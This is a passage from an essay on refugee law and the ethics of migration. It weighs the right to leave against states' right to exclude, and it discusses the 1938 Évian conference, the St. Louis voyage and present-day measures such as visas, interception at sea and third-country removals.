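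He also attacks the common argument that border control is justified because a sudden mass arrival could overwhelm a country. A sudden mass departure could ruin one too, and poor countries are already losing doctors and nurses. If the first danger justifies control over entry, the second should justify control over exit. Cole calls this an "illiberal symmetry" and quotes one of its defenders, the American scholar Richard Mayo-Smith, who wrote in 1890 that a state which feels weakened by emigration may forbid its people to leave. Cole wants the opposite symmetry, in which a state could refuse entry only on grounds as serious as those the Covenant requires for refusing exit.

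Bauböck thinks mass departure and mass arrival pose different dangers. If more than half the people of one democracy quickly moved to another and became the majority there, the first country might suffer badly, but those who remained would still govern themselves. The second would have to either deny the newcomers a vote and rule over them, or let them outvote the existing residents. This is a real difference between leaving and arriving, but, as Bauböck accepts, it supports control over entry only when migration is on an enormous scale. It is no reason for Velm to turn away one printer.

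Cole's charge of incoherence is weaker than his demand for justification. A right to leave has some content even if no state owes anyone entry. It forbids Orsa to shoot Ines at the fence or jail her for applying for a passport, and it matters a great deal to her if any country will admit her. Marques Pedro and Mindus trace the dispute to two ways of describing a border crossing. Physically it is one movement, so permitting only half of it seems absurd. In law it is two events, because one state registers an exit and another registers an entry, and permission for the first need not imply permission for the second. Both descriptions are accurate, so the logic of rights does not settle whether the law ought to protect the whole journey.

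### The willing partner

The political theorist David Miller compares the right to leave with the right to marry. Nobody may force an adult to stay single, yet no particular person has to accept that adult's proposal. A right can therefore be genuine even if using it depends on someone else's consent.

The American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman builds a theory on the same comparison. Sharp (2023) explains in *The Right to Emigrate* that Wellman regards citizenship as a kind of association, which people must be free to end. A state may not force a citizen to stay, just as a husband may not force his wife to stay married to him. But other states are also free not to associate, so they may refuse to admit the person who has left. The same principle yields both the right to leave and the right to exclude, which answers the charge that the two contradict each other.

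The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immigration* (2010) sets out several of the doubts critics have raised about the comparison itself. Choosing a spouse matters far more to a person than choosing fellow citizens matters to a country. A state that rejects an immigrant also keeps her off its territory by force, as well as declining her company. And Wellman's argument gives legitimate states only a presumptive right to exclude, which a strong enough claim could override.

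Miller's comparison works best if most people would get an offer from some state. Hassan Al Kontar, whose story Marques Pedro and Mindus tell, got none for months. He was a Syrian selling insurance in the United Arab Emirates when war broke out in Syria. His work permit and passport later expired, and he stayed on illegally because he feared that the Syrian army would conscript him if he went home. The Emirates arrested him and sent him to Malaysia, one of the few countries that admitted Syrians without a visa obtained in advance. In 2018 he was stuck in Kuala Lumpur's airport. Airlines would not let him board, and Cambodia refused him entry and sent him back. He slept under a stairwell, ate what the airport staff gave him, and on his hundredth day applied to NASA to go to Mars. Several people reportedly offered to marry him so that he could leave.

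The marriage offers did not get him out, and his case shows where the comparison with marriage fails. A woman who leaves her husband can live alone, but someone who leaves a state needs another to go to, because states control almost all the habitable land on earth. A person whom nobody will marry can still live a single life, though it may be a sad one. The refusals Al Kontar met left him in a departure hall, and after Malaysia arrested him on 1 October he seemed likely to end up in Syria. Each state could say that it had merely declined to take him, but the combined effect of their refusals was to confine him.

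Canada admitted him as a permanent resident on 26 November 2018, after 58 days in detention. Volunteers had campaigned for him and newspapers around the world had covered his case. A defender of Miller could say that the man did find a willing partner in the end, but he found one through publicity, which most people in his position do not get.

The willing-partner reply therefore succeeds against a general right to immigrate, and it explains why Velm may turn away an Orsan who merely prefers its climate. But it doesn't justify a system in which every state can refuse a person in danger. Wellman doesn't have to claim that it does, because his right to exclude is only presumptive.

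### One open door, or a door for people in danger

A position between Cole's and Wellman's is possible, in which states owe a duty jointly. Each could refuse a particular person, but together they would have to ensure that one of them accepted her. Bauböck's requirement of one open room amounts to this, and Cassin's plan of 1948 would have made an institution responsible for it. Beaufort wanted to limit that plan so that the United Nations would act only if states were unwilling or unable to provide asylum themselves. The Belgian delegate liked it partly because disputes could then go to the International Court of Justice.

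Under a joint duty, every government can wait for another to act. Bauböck suggests choosing a country by how near it is, how rich it is, whether it contributed to the crisis, and whether the refugee has family or cultural ties there. These criteria will often point to one country, but they can also point to several, and without an authority to decide between them a refugee could wait years while governments argue over who should admit them. Such an authority would have power over states' own decisions on entry, and most delegates rejected even a mild form of that power in 1948.

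Another middle position gives a right of entry only to people in danger. In Bauböck's building, the guard of the next room asks why you have knocked. The strongest answer is that your own guard is a criminal who may kill you. Extreme poverty comes next, then a spouse in the other room, then useful skills, and last the fact that the other room is nicer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that starts from the host's interests and reaches a similar result. A newcomer gives the citizens a duty to protect her rights, and people normally may not impose duties on strangers without their consent. But if she cannot get adequate protection anywhere else, she may be entitled to enter without permission.

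This view fits refugees well, and it identifies the people each state may not refuse. It also raises a hard question of proof, because Velm must decide whether Ines is in danger and whether another country would protect her, and Velm may have an interest in finding that another country would. Sharp discusses a related account, in which the right to leave is a "safety valve" for people whose states endanger or fail to protect them. He thinks this account is correct but incomplete, because it would plainly be wrong for Norway to forbid Norwegians to leave, even though they are in no danger.

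He also argues that the wrong is more than a loss of places to go. He imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then bans emigration. Canadians can now travel over a much larger area than before, but the ban still wrongs them because they cannot leave that one government's rule. He explains this by arguing that being able to leave makes it easier to escape a position of social inferiority. Whether or not that is right, the example shows that "freedom of movement" can mean either having territory to move around in or being able to leave a government's rule. Ines already had all of Orsa to move around in, and more territory under the same ministry would not have made her safer.

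Some philosophers go further and treat asylum as compensation for a system of states that assigns people to governments without asking them. On any of the middle views, states have a duty to admit people because they have divided up the land and restricted entry to it.

### Soviet exit controls and American entry limits

The Soviet Union held to the position Pavlov had defended in 1948. Those it refused to let leave included the Russian wives of British and American citizens, and in 1949 the General Assembly condemned this by 39 votes to 6. Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to emigrate. To get one, they usually had to show an invitation from a relative abroad and papers from their employer, so they could lose their jobs just for applying. Officials often refused, saying the applicant had once known state secrets. The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973, but Article 12 allows restrictions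 for national security, so such a refusal could look lawful even when the secrets were years out of date.

In August 1972 the Soviet government put a heavy tax on emigrants with a higher education. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the American Trade Act, which President Ford signed on 3 January 1975. The Jackson–Vanik amendment withheld normal tariffs and American government credits from any country with a communist economy that denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee. The president could waive the penalty if he had assurances that emigration would become freer.

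The amendment set a penalty for violating the right to leave, which the Covenant had not done. Its effectiveness is hard to judge. The Soviet government rejected the trade terms within weeks. Jewish emigration, about 35,000 in 1973, had fallen sharply by 1975, then climbed to about 51,000 in 1979 and was below 1,000 in 1984. The amendment was in force during both the rise and the collapse, so relations between Washington and Moscow probably mattered more.

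Under Mikhail Gorbachev it became much easier to leave the Soviet Union, and about 71,000 Jews left in 1989. The United States had for years presumed that Soviet Jews who applied for admission were refugees. In the autumn of 1988 its officials began to require each applicant to provide evidence of a well-founded fear of persecution, and turned some down. From 1 October 1989 new applicants generally had to apply in Moscow instead of travelling first to Vienna and Rome, and the United States set a ceiling of 50,000 Soviet refugees for the coming year. In November Congress passed the Lautenberg Amendment, which made it easier for Soviet Jews, Evangelical Christians and some others to qualify as refugees but left the ceiling in place.

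On Miller's view, the United States was consistent, because it had demanded that Moscow let people go but had never promised to take them all. Most of the Jews who left could also settle in Israel under its Law of Return, and more than 180,000 Soviet immigrants arrived there in 1990. Many would have preferred America, but Bauböck ranks such a preference as the weakest reason for entry. Soviet Pentecostals had no country with a similar law, so the same American ceiling that narrowed a Jewish applicant's choice could leave a Pentecostal applicant with nowhere to go.

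The episode supports Cole on a different point. The right to leave had required little of other countries while Moscow prevented most people from using it. Once large numbers could leave, the country that had campaigned hardest for the right limited how many people it would admit.

### Which conditions the law secures

The law protects exit more than it protects the other four conditions of refuge. Article 12 requires a state that wants to stop a person from leaving to justify each restriction. In practice, Ines would have to take her complaint to Orsa's own courts or to a UN committee that cannot open the border for her, so she went over the hills at night.

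The law also supports a host that has already decided to help. Velm is free to grant asylum, and Orsa has no right to treat this as an unfriendly act. But the law cannot make Velm's officials independent of Orsa or replace the gas if Orsa turns it off. Ines has rights under the Refugee Convention, but these grow as Velm regularises her stay, and Velm decides whether she may settle.

Entry depends mostly on each state's will. Ines's right to enter Orsa is no use to her. If she reaches Velm's border, the ban on refoulement may oblige Velm to let her in, at least on the reading that Lauterpacht and Bethlehem defend. Until she reaches another country's border or comes under its officials' control, no general rule prevents all other countries from refusing her.

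## The Évian conference of 1938 and refusal by nearly every state

In July 1938, delegates from 32 states met at Évian, a French resort on Lake Geneva, to discuss the people whom Germany was driving out. Most were Jews who had not yet reached another country's border, so no state had a legal duty to admit them. Delegate after delegate expressed sympathy and explained why his government could not take many more.

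### Pressed to leave, with nowhere to go

About 525,000 Jews lived in Germany when the Nazis came to power in 1933. About 150,000 had left by 1938, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Emigration and the Evian Conference*. *No support for Jews fleeing Nazi Germany at Evian conference* (Roscic, 2026) puts the number nearer 200,000. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, another 185,000 Jews came under its rule. Crowds and officials in Vienna humiliated Jews in public, and many who had hoped to stay decided to leave.

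The German government wanted Jews to leave, but Roscic reports that it first took almost all their property and savings, and let them go only if they could show a visa or a travel ticket. She adds that it also wanted them to arrive penniless, so that they would burden the countries that took them in and turn people there against refugees.

Leaving Orsa and entering Velm were separate problems for Ines, but for a Jew in Vienna, leaving one country and entering another were closely linked. If a foreign consul refused him a visa, he might be unable to leave Germany as well as unable to enter the consul's country, and consuls often refused people without money.

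Countries that refugees had already reached expected more to arrive. Przystanek Historia, a Polish history site, reports that the Netherlands tightened its border controls and France stopped issuing entry visas to holders of Austrian passports.

### The American invitation

Less than two weeks after Germany annexed Austria, President Roosevelt (1938), in *State Department Release on Help for German Refugees*, proposed a committee of governments to help political refugees emigrate from Austria and Germany. Private organisations would pay for the emigration. No country would be "expected or asked" to receive more immigrants than its existing laws allowed, so a government could agree to the whole proposal without changing its immigration policy.

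Roosevelt had little room to offer more. Only Congress could raise the immigration quotas it had set in 1924, and voters did not want it to. In a poll that *Fortune* magazine published in the month of the conference, almost 68 per cent of respondents wanted to keep refugees out and fewer than 5 per cent wanted higher quotas, according to the educational site About Holocaust.

Britain and the United States, two of the states with the most places to offer, agreed before the conference not to embarrass each other. Britain would attend only if the conference did not discuss Palestine, which Britain governed under a League of Nations mandate and where many of the refugees most wanted to go. According to Roscic, the British promised in return not to mention that the United States was leaving its own quotas unfilled.

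Italy did not attend the conference. *The Ambassador in Italy (Phillips) to the Secretary of State* reports the Italian foreign minister's explanation that the German and Italian regimes were so similar that Germany's political refugees would be hostile to both.

### What the delegates said

The history website HistoryCentral reproduces the verbatim record. Myron Taylor, a businessman and friend of Roosevelt's who led the American delegation, compared the expulsions to dumping cheap goods on foreign markets. He announced that the United States had combined its German and Austrian quotas, allowing 27,370 people to enter each year. The educational site DocsTeach compares that number with the 300,000 applicants on waiting lists for American visas. At that rate, admitting them all would have taken about eleven years.

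Lord Winterton said that Britain was fully populated, still had unemployment and could offer asylum only "within narrow limits", but he reported that most of the refugees Britain had admitted had been able to stay. Henry Bérenger said that France had more than 200,000 refugees and had reached, if not passed, "the extreme point of saturation".

These three governments could at least point to refugees they had already taken. Some of the large, thinly settled countries were more guarded. The next day, according to HistoryCentral's transcript, Thomas White of Australia said that "as we have no real racial problem, we are not desirous of importing one". Hume Wrong said that Canada generally barred immigrants from continental Europe, except close relatives of residents and some farmers. He conceded that these exceptions covered few political refugees.

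Most Latin American delegates said they wanted farmers. Brazil had never filled its annual quotas of 3,099 immigrants for Germany and 1,655 for Austria, but it reserved 80 per cent of each for farmers and agricultural experts. Since most German Jews lived in towns and worked in trade or the professions, such offers excluded most of them without mentioning Jews. Argentina's delegate cited a better record, saying that in 1935 his country had admitted 32 Jewish immigrants for every 48 who entered the United States, which had ten times its population.

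The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *8 Latin American Countries Pledge Aid to Refugees at Evian Parley* reports that Colombia's delegate asked why the conference was discussing only the victims. The delegate proposed that a sub-committee examine whether international law could force Germany to stop expelling its own citizens. If Germany was breaking the law, the delegate argued, other countries should treat it as an outcast. The conference didn't take up the proposal.

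The refugees' own organisations had little chance to speak, though they were supposed to pay for resettlement. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German educational site, a sub-committee heard 24 spokesmen for ten minutes each, and later cut the time to five minutes. Golda Meir, a future prime minister of Israel, came as an observer for the Jews of Palestine and could not address the delegates.

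Winterton mentioned Palestine only on the last day. According to HistoryCentral's record of that session, he called opening it to all Jewish refugees "wholly untenable". He said that 300,000 Jews had entered since 1920, including more than 40,000 German Jews in the previous few years. Britain, he said, was temporarily restricting entry to preserve the existing balance of population. He instead offered the possibility of gradual, small-scale settlement in Kenya.

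### The Dominican offer

Only the Dominican Republic offered places on a scale that matched the problem. Its delegate publicly promised land to agricultural immigrants, and its government told Taylor that it would take up to 100,000 refugees. The government of its ruler, Rafael Trujillo, had massacred black Haitians the year before, and the Holocaust Memorial Museum writes that he wanted to repair his reputation and bring white wealth into the country.

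The Dominican offer to take 100,000 refugees came with limits. JTA's *Text of the Dominican Republic’s Refugee Offer* (1939) prints a letter of October 1939 in which a Dominican diplomat restated the offer. The 100,000 would come over as many years as they needed to become self-supporting, starting with about 500 families, who would mainly work the land. A private corporation would select them, subject to the government's approval, and would pay for their journey and their care on arrival. The letter also promised them full civil and religious rights, and citizenship after about two years, so it offered the lawful status that many refugees in Europe lacked.

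By then Germany had invaded Poland and civilians could hardly cross the Atlantic. Roscic reports that only a few hundred Jews reached the Dominican Republic, less than one per cent of the 100,000 Trujillo had offered to take. His motives did not harm those who arrived, and a leader with better motives would have faced the same shortage of money, ships and time.

### The resolution of 14 July

The conference adopted its main resolution unanimously. The full text, reproduced in Yad Vashem's *Decisions taken at the Evian Conference on Jewish Refugees, July 1938*, never uses the words "Jew" or "persecution" and calls the people concerned "involuntary emigrants". Its opening paragraphs describe at length the difficulties these emigrants cause for other countries, including unemployment, threats to public order and strained administration. The resolution does not criticize Germany, and the delegates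 declare themselves "persuaded" that Germany will help by letting emigrants take their property with them, although it had given them little reason to think so.

Under the first recommendation, the new committee should help people who have left Germany or Austria without settling permanently elsewhere, and people still there who must emigrate because of their political opinions, religious beliefs or racial origin. The refugee definition that governments adopted in 1951 leaves out this second group. Przystanek Historia counts the wider definition as one of the conference's successes because it allowed the committee to negotiate with Germany about future departures as well as deal with people who had already fled.

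But the resolution's wide definition gives nobody a right, so it commits governments to little. The resolution contains no number of places, no method of dividing refugees among states and no promise not to turn them back. Each government is to report, in strict confidence, how many immigrants it might receive "under its existing laws and practices". Governments "should not assume any obligations" for financing the emigration.

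The most practical recommendation was that people who could not get the usual official documents should be able to use whatever others they had. Even this met resistance from Chile, whose delegate recorded that his government could accept only passports properly issued by a government. For most of these people, that meant the government that was expelling them.

At the private meeting that adopted the resolution, Taylor said that it bound governments only so far as they decided "in their sovereign right", according to HistoryCentral's record. Colombia, which had wanted to examine Germany's conduct, now said that its support implied no intervention in another state's internal affairs.

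The German government remarked with pleasure how "astounding" it was that countries criticised its treatment of the Jews but would not admit them. The Jewish Virtual Library's *German Paper Ridicules Evian Conference* translates a German newspaper headline as "No One Wants To Have Them".

### The Intergovernmental Committee

The resolution created the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees, which first met in London on 3 August. Its director had to persuade Germany to allow orderly emigration and other governments to provide permanent homes. He had nothing to offer Germany and no authority over the other governments, and member states gave the Committee virtually no money.

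George Rublee, an American lawyer and the Committee's first director, negotiated a plan with German officials in the winter of 1938–39. Under the plan, 150,000 Jews of working age would emigrate over several years and their families would follow, with the emigration paid for partly from Jewish property in Germany. The plan depended on finding countries that would admit the emigrants, and the Committee had found very few places when the war began.

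In October 1939, fifteen months after Évian, Roosevelt asked the Committee's officers to settle the 200,000 to 300,000 refugees remaining from before the war. JTA's *Refugee Parley Decides to Launch Philippine, Dominican Settlement at Once* (1939) reports that they decided to begin with demonstration settlements by "token groups" of pioneers.

### The Wagner–Rogers bill and the St. Louis

In November 1938, in the pogrom known as Kristallnacht, the Nazis organised attacks on Jews, their businesses and their synagogues across Germany and Austria. American newspapers described the attacks in detail, but in a poll at the time 71 per cent of Americans still opposed changing the quotas to admit more Jewish refugees.

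Senator Robert Wagner and Representative Edith Rogers then proposed to admit 20,000 refugee children over two years, outside the quota. Children would not compete for jobs, which removed the most common objection to refugees. But opponents in the Senate insisted on counting the children against the existing quota, so each child would have taken an adult's place. The bill never came to a vote. Britain did admit nearly 10,000 children without their parents before the war.

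On 13 May 1939 the German liner St. Louis left Hamburg for Havana with 937 passengers, almost all of them Jewish refugees. Most had applied for American visas and intended to wait in Cuba until their turn came on the waiting list. The Cuban government had cancelled their landing permits shortly before they sailed, and it let only 28 of them land. The ship then sailed close to Florida, but the United States would not admit the passengers ahead of others on the list, and Canada did not take them either. The St. Louis turned back towards Europe with just over 900 passengers.

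They did not have to return to Germany. A Jewish relief organisation guaranteed their upkeep, and within a few days Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed that each would take some of them.

| Country | Passengers admitted |
| --- | --- |
| Britain | 288 |
| France | 224 |
| Belgium | 214 |
| Netherlands | 181 |

In June 1939 the four offers of refuge looked equally good, and all four governments were independent of Germany. A year later Germany had conquered three of the countries. Nearly all the passengers whom Britain had taken survived the war, but 254 of those who landed on the Continent died in the Holocaust because the countries that had willingly admitted them were not strong enough to keep Germany out.

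### Those who got out

The Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that more than 60 per cent of German and Austrian Jews fled. Emigration rose sharply between 1938 and 1940. The United States had taken more than 100,000 Jewish refugees by 1940, more than any other country. Others went to Britain, Palestine and Latin America. About 100,000 fled to European countries that Germany later overran, where many of them were murdered. In all, more than 230,000 German and Austrian Jews died.

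Shanghai took in about 17,000 refugees, although no authority had decided to admit them. Roscic notes that the port had no passport controls. Foreign powers ran part of the city and Japan had seized the Chinese districts in 1937, but none of these authorities checked arrivals. Refugees therefore needed no visa to enter Shanghai, though they might need one to leave Germany. Ho Feng Shan, the Chinese consul-general in Vienna, issued thousands of visas.

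In the second half of 1939 the authorities in Shanghai began to restrict entry. Japan, Germany's ally, later controlled the whole city and confined the refugees to one poor district, but it did not hand them over and most survived. So one of the largest places of refuge was a port where, until the 1939 restrictions, no government was exercising its right to exclude people. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which refuge comes from a host state's generosity.

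Numbers like these have led some historians to reject the usual verdict on the period. William Rubinstein's *The Myth of Rescue* (1997) argues that the democracies' refusal to admit Jewish refugees in the 1930s is largely a myth, since most German Jews escaped and the democracies took many of them. Rubinstein is right that it is false to say nobody would take them. It is also unfair to judge the delegates as though they knew about the death camps, which did not yet exist.

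Neither point is a good defence of the conference itself. Emigration rose after 1938 mainly because persecution grew worse, the United States began to fill its existing quotas, and Britain relaxed its rules after Kristallnacht. Przystanek Historia sets aside what the delegates could not have known and still finds little to praise, because governments made gestures and avoided commitments. The conference did what the invitation had promised, which was to create a committee and leave every country's laws alone, but this was not what the people on the American waiting list needed.

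### Why the refusals came together

A refugee's chance of finding one government out of 32 that will admit him depends on how independently the governments make their decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 32 states refuses with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent. If they all follow the same reasoning, they act as one state and the chance is 90 per cent. In intermediate cases, the states might form four blocs, each copying a leader who refuses with probability 0.9, or there might be an even chance that they all reason alike and an even chance that each decides for itself.

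| How the 32 states decide | Chance that all refuse |
| --- | --- |
| Each independently | About 3% |
| Even chance of shared or independent reasoning | About 47% |
| Four blocs, each copying a leader | About 66% |
| All by the same reasoning | 90% |

An average of 3.2 of the 32 states accept in every row, but the distribution differs. When states decide independently, a few nearly always accept, whereas when they reason alike, usually none accept and occasionally all 32 do. The model leaves out the size of each offer, which matters a great deal. Not every state refused in 1938, but a few hundred places in the Dominican Republic still left almost all the refugees without one.

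The refusals in 1938 were similar partly because most of these countries had high unemployment and antisemitism was widespread, so governments could reach the same decision independently. But the speeches also show governments reacting to each other's refusals.

Switzerland is the clearest case. HistoryCentral's *Evian Committee*, the transcript of 11 July, records the account of Heinrich Rothmund, a police official whose office would agree with Germany that autumn on a mark for Jews' passports. Rothmund said that Switzerland had left its frontier open in 1933, and some 10,000 German Jews entered at Basel alone in six months. They could then fairly easily get permission to move on to other countries. After the annexation of Austria, another 3,000 to 4,000 people arrived in about three weeks. All of Austria's other neighbours had closed their frontiers, Rothmund said, so Switzerland had to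 require visas again. Each closed border sent more people to the borders that were still open and gave the governments there a stronger reason to close them.

Refusals overseas had a similar effect in Europe. The Netherlands had between 24,000 and 25,000 refugees and was admitting new ones only in exceptional cases. Its delegate said that as those refugees left, it might admit others temporarily if their final emigration was sufficiently guaranteed. When Canada or Brazil refused someone, the Dutch therefore had less reason to admit him while he waited.

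Other governments explicitly tied their offers to what the rest did. Belgium said that its share must be "dependent on, and in proportion to" what other states accepted. Mexico would admit refugees in proportion to the numbers that others took. Costa Rica, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama would ask their governments about accepting a percentage if all 32 states accepted a similar one, calculated by territory. That would have sent far more people to Canada and Brazil than to Panama, and nobody expected Canada or Brazil to agree. Haiti preferred to see what the others decided. Conditional offers like these have the same result as refusals when every state waits for another to start.

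Australia was not prepared to attend the conference unless Britain did, according to Bartrop's *Australia's Participation and Performance at the Evian Conference* (2018). France was still setting such conditions in December, after Kristallnacht, when Bérenger offered 10,000 places in French colonies if Britain and the United States made a comparable contribution, according to JTA's *France Ready to Admit 10,000 to Colonies, Refugee Body Told* (1938).

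Governments also feared that accepting one group of refugees would lead to more expulsions. Poland and Romania, which had large Jewish minorities, sent observers to Évian. Welles, in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Rumania (Gunther)*, warned that if any country took the new committee as encouragement to create more refugees, the United States and others might become less willing to help. Winterton said much the same in his opening speech, ten years before Corbet used the argument against a duty to admit refugees. This fear gave every state a reason to refuse, and the reason grew stronger as the number of people in danger increased.

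If states refused partly because others did, an offer from one might have encouraged others. Jochen Thies, a German historian whom Roscic quotes, thinks Britain should have offered 120,000 to 150,000 places across its empire. He thinks Roosevelt could then have persuaded Americans to take about 200,000, and some South American states would have followed. The British and American places would have been enough for well over half of the Jews still in Germany and Austria. The American part is doubtful, given the polls and Congress's control of the quotas. The rest is more plausible, because the Belgian and Mexican governments had said publicly that they would do more if others did. When the St. Louis turned back, four governments agreed to share its passengers, but there were only 900 of them and someone else paid.

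The Jews who escaped were able to because Germany did not govern New York, London or Shanghai. But no other sovereign had to admit them, and each could cite the others' refusals as a reason for its own.

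## How states keep refugees from reaching protection

Under the 1951 Convention, a state owes a refugee almost nothing until she reaches its border or comes under its officials' control. A government that wants fewer refugees therefore has a strong incentive to stop them on the way.

Velm could have avoided sheltering Ines if a clerk in one of its consulates had refused her a visa. The clerk would have looked at her bank statement without learning whether she was a refugee. Most measures that stop people before they arrive share this fault. They block people with strong asylum claims along with people who have none, because telling them apart would require hearing each person's case.

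### Visas and airline fines

Suppose Ines had tried to reach Tarn, a rich country across the sea from Orsa. Tarn requires Orsans to have visas, and hardly any country issues visas for claiming asylum. To get a tourist visa, she would have had to persuade the consul that she intended to go home.

In 2016 a Syrian couple from Aleppo asked the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas so that they and their two children could claim asylum in Belgium. Belgium refused. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed their complaint, M.N. and Others v. Belgium, because their visa application had not brought them under Belgium's jurisdiction. If the family had reached Brussels airport, Belgium would have had to consider their claims.

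In April 2026, the United States directed its consulates to ask applicants for temporary visas whether they are afraid to return home, and to refuse those who say yes, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which cites *The Washington Post*. A refugee who hides her fear may get a visa, but the lie could damage her credibility when she later claims asylum.

Airlines enforce visa rules because governments fine them for carrying passengers without the right papers. An EU directive of 2001 offers member states several scales of penalty, one of which starts at €3,000 per passenger. The directive says it does not affect states' duties to refugees, but check-in staff cannot decide asylum claims. An airline risks a fine if it carries a refugee without a visa and usually risks nothing if it leaves her behind. This is a large part of why refugees pay smugglers for a place in a dinghy when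 a flight would be cheaper and much safer.

### Interception at sea

If Ines takes a boat, Tarn's navy may stop it before it reaches Tarn's waters. Two influential courts have disagreed about what a state owes people it stops there.

In September 1991 soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, and over the next six months the US Coast Guard picked up more than 34,000 Haitians at sea. At first, American officials interviewed them to find out who might be a refugee. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Coast Guard to return Haitians picked up at sea to Haiti without interviewing them, and President Clinton kept the order in force. The US Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in Sale v. Haitian Centers Council (1993).

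Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, relied partly on the exception in Article 33(2) for a refugee who endangers "the country in which he is". A refugee on the high seas is not in any country. Stevens reasoned that if the ban on return applied there, a dangerous refugee at sea would have protection that one on land would lack, which the drafters could hardly have intended. He also read "return" narrowly, as turning someone away at the border. He acknowledged that gathering up refugees at sea and taking them back might violate the spirit of the article. Justice Blackmun answered in dissent that the Haitians were refugees and the Coast Guard was returning them, which the words forbid. His reading fits the text better, since Article 33(1) specifies where a state may not send a refugee and sets no condition on where the state finds her.

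The European case began on 6 May 2009, when Italian ships stopped three boats carrying about 200 people some 35 nautical miles south of Lampedusa. The crews took them aboard and, without telling them where they were going, landed them in Tripoli. Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy (2012), the court ruled unanimously in their favour. It held that Italy had continuous and exclusive control over them from the moment they boarded its ships, and that it had exposed them to ill-treatment in Libya and to the risk that Libya would send them on to Somalia or Eritrea.

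The Strasbourg judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers everyone within a state's jurisdiction, so they did not have to say that Sale misread the Refugee Convention. Even so, under the two rulings an American ship could return Ines to Orsa without asking her a question, while an Italian ship could not.

Hirsi also gave European governments a reason to keep refugees off their own ships. In 2017 Italy agreed to equip and train Libya's coastguard, which could then return people to Libya without using Italian ships. In 2025 the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint about one such interception because Italy had not controlled the Libyan ship, even though the rescue centre in Rome had passed on the distress call.

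### Closed land borders

American law allows a person to apply for asylum if she is in the United States or "arrives in" it. Under a practice called metering, border agents turn people away before they can enter. WKYU's *The Trump administration has undercut the U.S. asylum program* traces the practice to the Obama administration and says that President Trump expanded it in his first term. Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows policy to curtail asylum claims* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court allowed it by six votes to three on 25 June 2026. As in Sale, American duties stop at the edge of American territory, even when the person turned back is right in front of the agent.

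Getting past the agent would not currently help her, because when Trump took office in January 2025 he also barred people who cross the southern border illegally from claiming asylum. David Bier of the libertarian Cato Institute, cited by Mediafax, found that the monthly number of asylum seekers there fell from nearly 40,000 in December 2024 to 26 in February 2025.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court found President Trump's asylum ban at the US-Mexico border unlawful, but the ruling is on hold. The Supreme Court agreed on 13 November to decide the case and will rule by June 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court agrees to rule on Trump's asylum ban* (2026). Both sides agree that officials may refuse asylum to an individual who qualifies for it. The administration argues that it may therefore refuse a whole category of people and need not accept applications it would reject,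 according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court to hear Trump's asylum ban at US-Mexico border*. Its opponents reply that the law requires individual decisions and that a president cannot stop people from applying.

The European Union has tightened its borders but kept the right to apply for asylum. Under its Pact on Migration and Asylum, which took effect in June 2026, people from countries whose nationals rarely obtain protection go through a fast procedure at or near the border. Until the procedure ends, the law treats them as not having entered the EU. Unlike the Refugee Convention, the Pact also requires every member state to help the states under most pressure by taking in applicants, paying or sending other support.

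Some governments have gone beyond the Pact. Context's *Asylum seekers brace for bleak 2026 as countries clamp down* (2026) reports that Germany said it would reject undocumented asylum seekers at its borders, and that in 2025 Greece temporarily suspended claims from people arriving from North Africa.

### Removal to a "safe" third country

A state that cannot send Ines to Orsa may still send her to a safe third country. That country might then send her on to Orsa, which lawyers call chain refoulement. Nobody in the first country then has to decide to return her to Orsa.

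Under an agreement of April 2022, Britain planned to fly some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and let those it recognised as refugees stay. On 15 November 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the policy unlawful because Rwanda might return genuine refugees to the countries they had fled.

The judges accepted that Rwanda had made its promises in good faith but doubted that it could keep them with the asylum system it had. Evidence from UNHCR showed that between 2020 and 2022 Rwanda had rejected every claim from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis, although all three countries were at war for some or all of that time. Rwanda had also broken its promises under an earlier deal with Israel by secretly moving people to Uganda. It had done this while party to the Refugee Convention, so its signature on a treaty was poor evidence, on its own, of how it would treat asylum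 seekers.

In April 2024 Parliament responded with an Act requiring officials and courts to treat Rwanda as safe. The Act changed what British judges could find, but it could not improve how Rwanda decided asylum claims. A new British government abandoned the scheme that July, after four people had gone to Rwanda voluntarily.

The United States is using third countries on a much larger scale. It has sent about 25,000 people to more than two dozen countries other than their own, the vast majority to Mexico, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets quick deportations to third countries resume* (2026). Many had lost their cases but had a judge's order barring their return home. Such an order, known as withholding of removal, covers only the country where the person would be in danger, so the government can still send them to another.

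A US policy of March 2025 lets officials deport people to a third country without telling them which one, if its government has given a blanket assurance that it will not persecute or torture deportees. CBS News' *Supreme Court revives Trump's third-country deportation policy for now* describes Latin Americans who learned only hours before take-off, or during the flight, that they were going to Liberia. They had little or no time to explain why Liberia might be dangerous for them.

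Moussa Diawara, a Malian, had lived in the United States for about 25 years and had an order against his return to Mali. Rahman (2026), in *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations*, reports that the government deported him to Ghana, where he says officials put him on a flight to Mali within five days. The Department of Homeland Security answered that Ghana had promised he would be safe. If his account is right, Ghana broke that promise within days. The department also questioned whether his fears were credible, which is hard to reconcile with the order, since a judge should grant one only after accepting that the danger is real.

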